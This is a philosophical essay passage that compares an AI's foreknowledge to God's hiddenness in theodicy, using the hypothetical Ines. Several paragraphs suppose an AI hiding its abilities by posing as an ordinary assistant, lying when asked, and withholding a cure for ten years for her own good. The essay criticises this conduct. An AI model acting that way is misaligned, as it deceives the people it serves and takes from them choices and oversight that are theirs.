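Knowing that the AI has the answer may still discourage people from thinking. Hick believed that God left people room by keeping out of sight. According to *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy* (1976), a discussion of his view, Hick's God creates people at an "epistemic distance", meaning that the world does not force them to recognise that God exists. In a passage quoted in *Problem of Evil*, Swinburne similarly says that a God who told people what their actions would lead to would be "far too close" and would leave them nothing to find out on their own.

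Swinburne also thinks that uncertainty gives people more chance to show their commitment to what is right. If a smoker isn't sure that he will get cancer, he can easily persuade himself that the risk is worth taking, and it is to his credit if he doesn't. If an AI told him the year smoking would kill him, he would lose this excuse, but he would still need self-control to refuse a cigarette after dinner.

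Whether effort becomes pointless depends on why a person wants the answer. If Ines is looking for a cure for her father's illness and the AI already has one, she should be delighted to stop looking. Few researchers would keep a disease going so that they had something to study, even though Swinburne thinks that being able to devote one's life to medical research is a great good, and that it requires diseases to exist. But if Ines wants to understand something for herself, it doesn't help her much that the AI understands it. She still has a reason to learn it, just as people have a reason to learn to read even though others already can.

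People can also choose not to learn something they could easily find out. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disease, choose not to take the test that would tell them whether they will get it. They marry and choose careers without knowing, and it would be strange to say that their lives are less their own because a test could tell them. Ines may likewise prefer not to know how her workshop will do.

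### Deciding how close it comes

People may be able to decide how closely an AI involves itself in their lives, which they can't do with God. They made the AI, they can observe it, and if they have kept enough control, they can change it. Ines needn't take it on faith that the AI saves drowning sailors, because she can look up what happened to the last ten. Her town could set rules in advance requiring the AI to save lives but not boats, and to say nothing about careers unless asked. Her neighbours would then share responsibility for what the AI allowed. If it let her boat sink, they couldn't call its inaction a mystery, and she could ask them at the next town meeting to defend the rule.

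An AI that people know about can't keep Hick's kind of distance unless it hides what it knows. Mill called the reasons people had invented for why God would keep his existence in doubt "very unfortunate specimens of casuistry". A well-meaning AI would have one fairly good reason to hide its knowledge, though. If it pretended to be an ordinary assistant that could do sums but couldn't forecast anybody's life, Ines would think as hard about boats as she would with no AI. It would not interfere with her choice, and her judgement might end up better than if she had known the truth.

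Whether this is deception depends on what she believes and what the AI does about it. If she knows that it can forecast her career and has asked it not to, its silence deceives her no more than a friend does by not revealing the end of a novel she is reading. If she does not know about this ability and it has presented itself as an ordinary assistant, it has deceived her even if everything it has said is true. If she asks whether it knows how the workshop will do and it says no, it has lied.

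The AI's silence can also do great harm. Suppose Ines gives up boats at 35 to nurse her father through an illness that she thinks nobody can cure. For ten years the AI has the cure and doesn't mention it, because nursing him is teaching her patience. She does become more patient, but when she finds out, she will be right to think that the AI took ten years from her and more than that from her father. Even Swinburne, who thinks God may allow a great deal of suffering, objects to something like this. He says God could have made a world in which other people only seemed to be in pain, so that we could choose whether to help them without anyone really suffering, but he thinks it would be wrong to let people make great sacrifices for others who didn't need help.

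Hiding also makes the republican complaint much stronger. Ines can argue with an AI she knows about, or campaign to limit it, but she can't contest a power she has never heard of. The philosophers Price and Vold imagine ethical machines that limit people's options so skilfully that "we don't notice the fences", and ask whether we want to live in a "well-curated moral zoo". The AI we are discussing has put up no fences, but if it conceals what it knows, Ines can't check this.

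So it matters whether Ines knows that the AI knows. Keeping her ignorant might make her think harder, but the AI would be causing her to be wrong about something important in her own life. It would be better for the AI to keep quiet and for everyone to know that it was doing so. Ines would then know that she could always ask. On a cold February day with no orders for boats, she would probably want to, and she would need some firmness not to.
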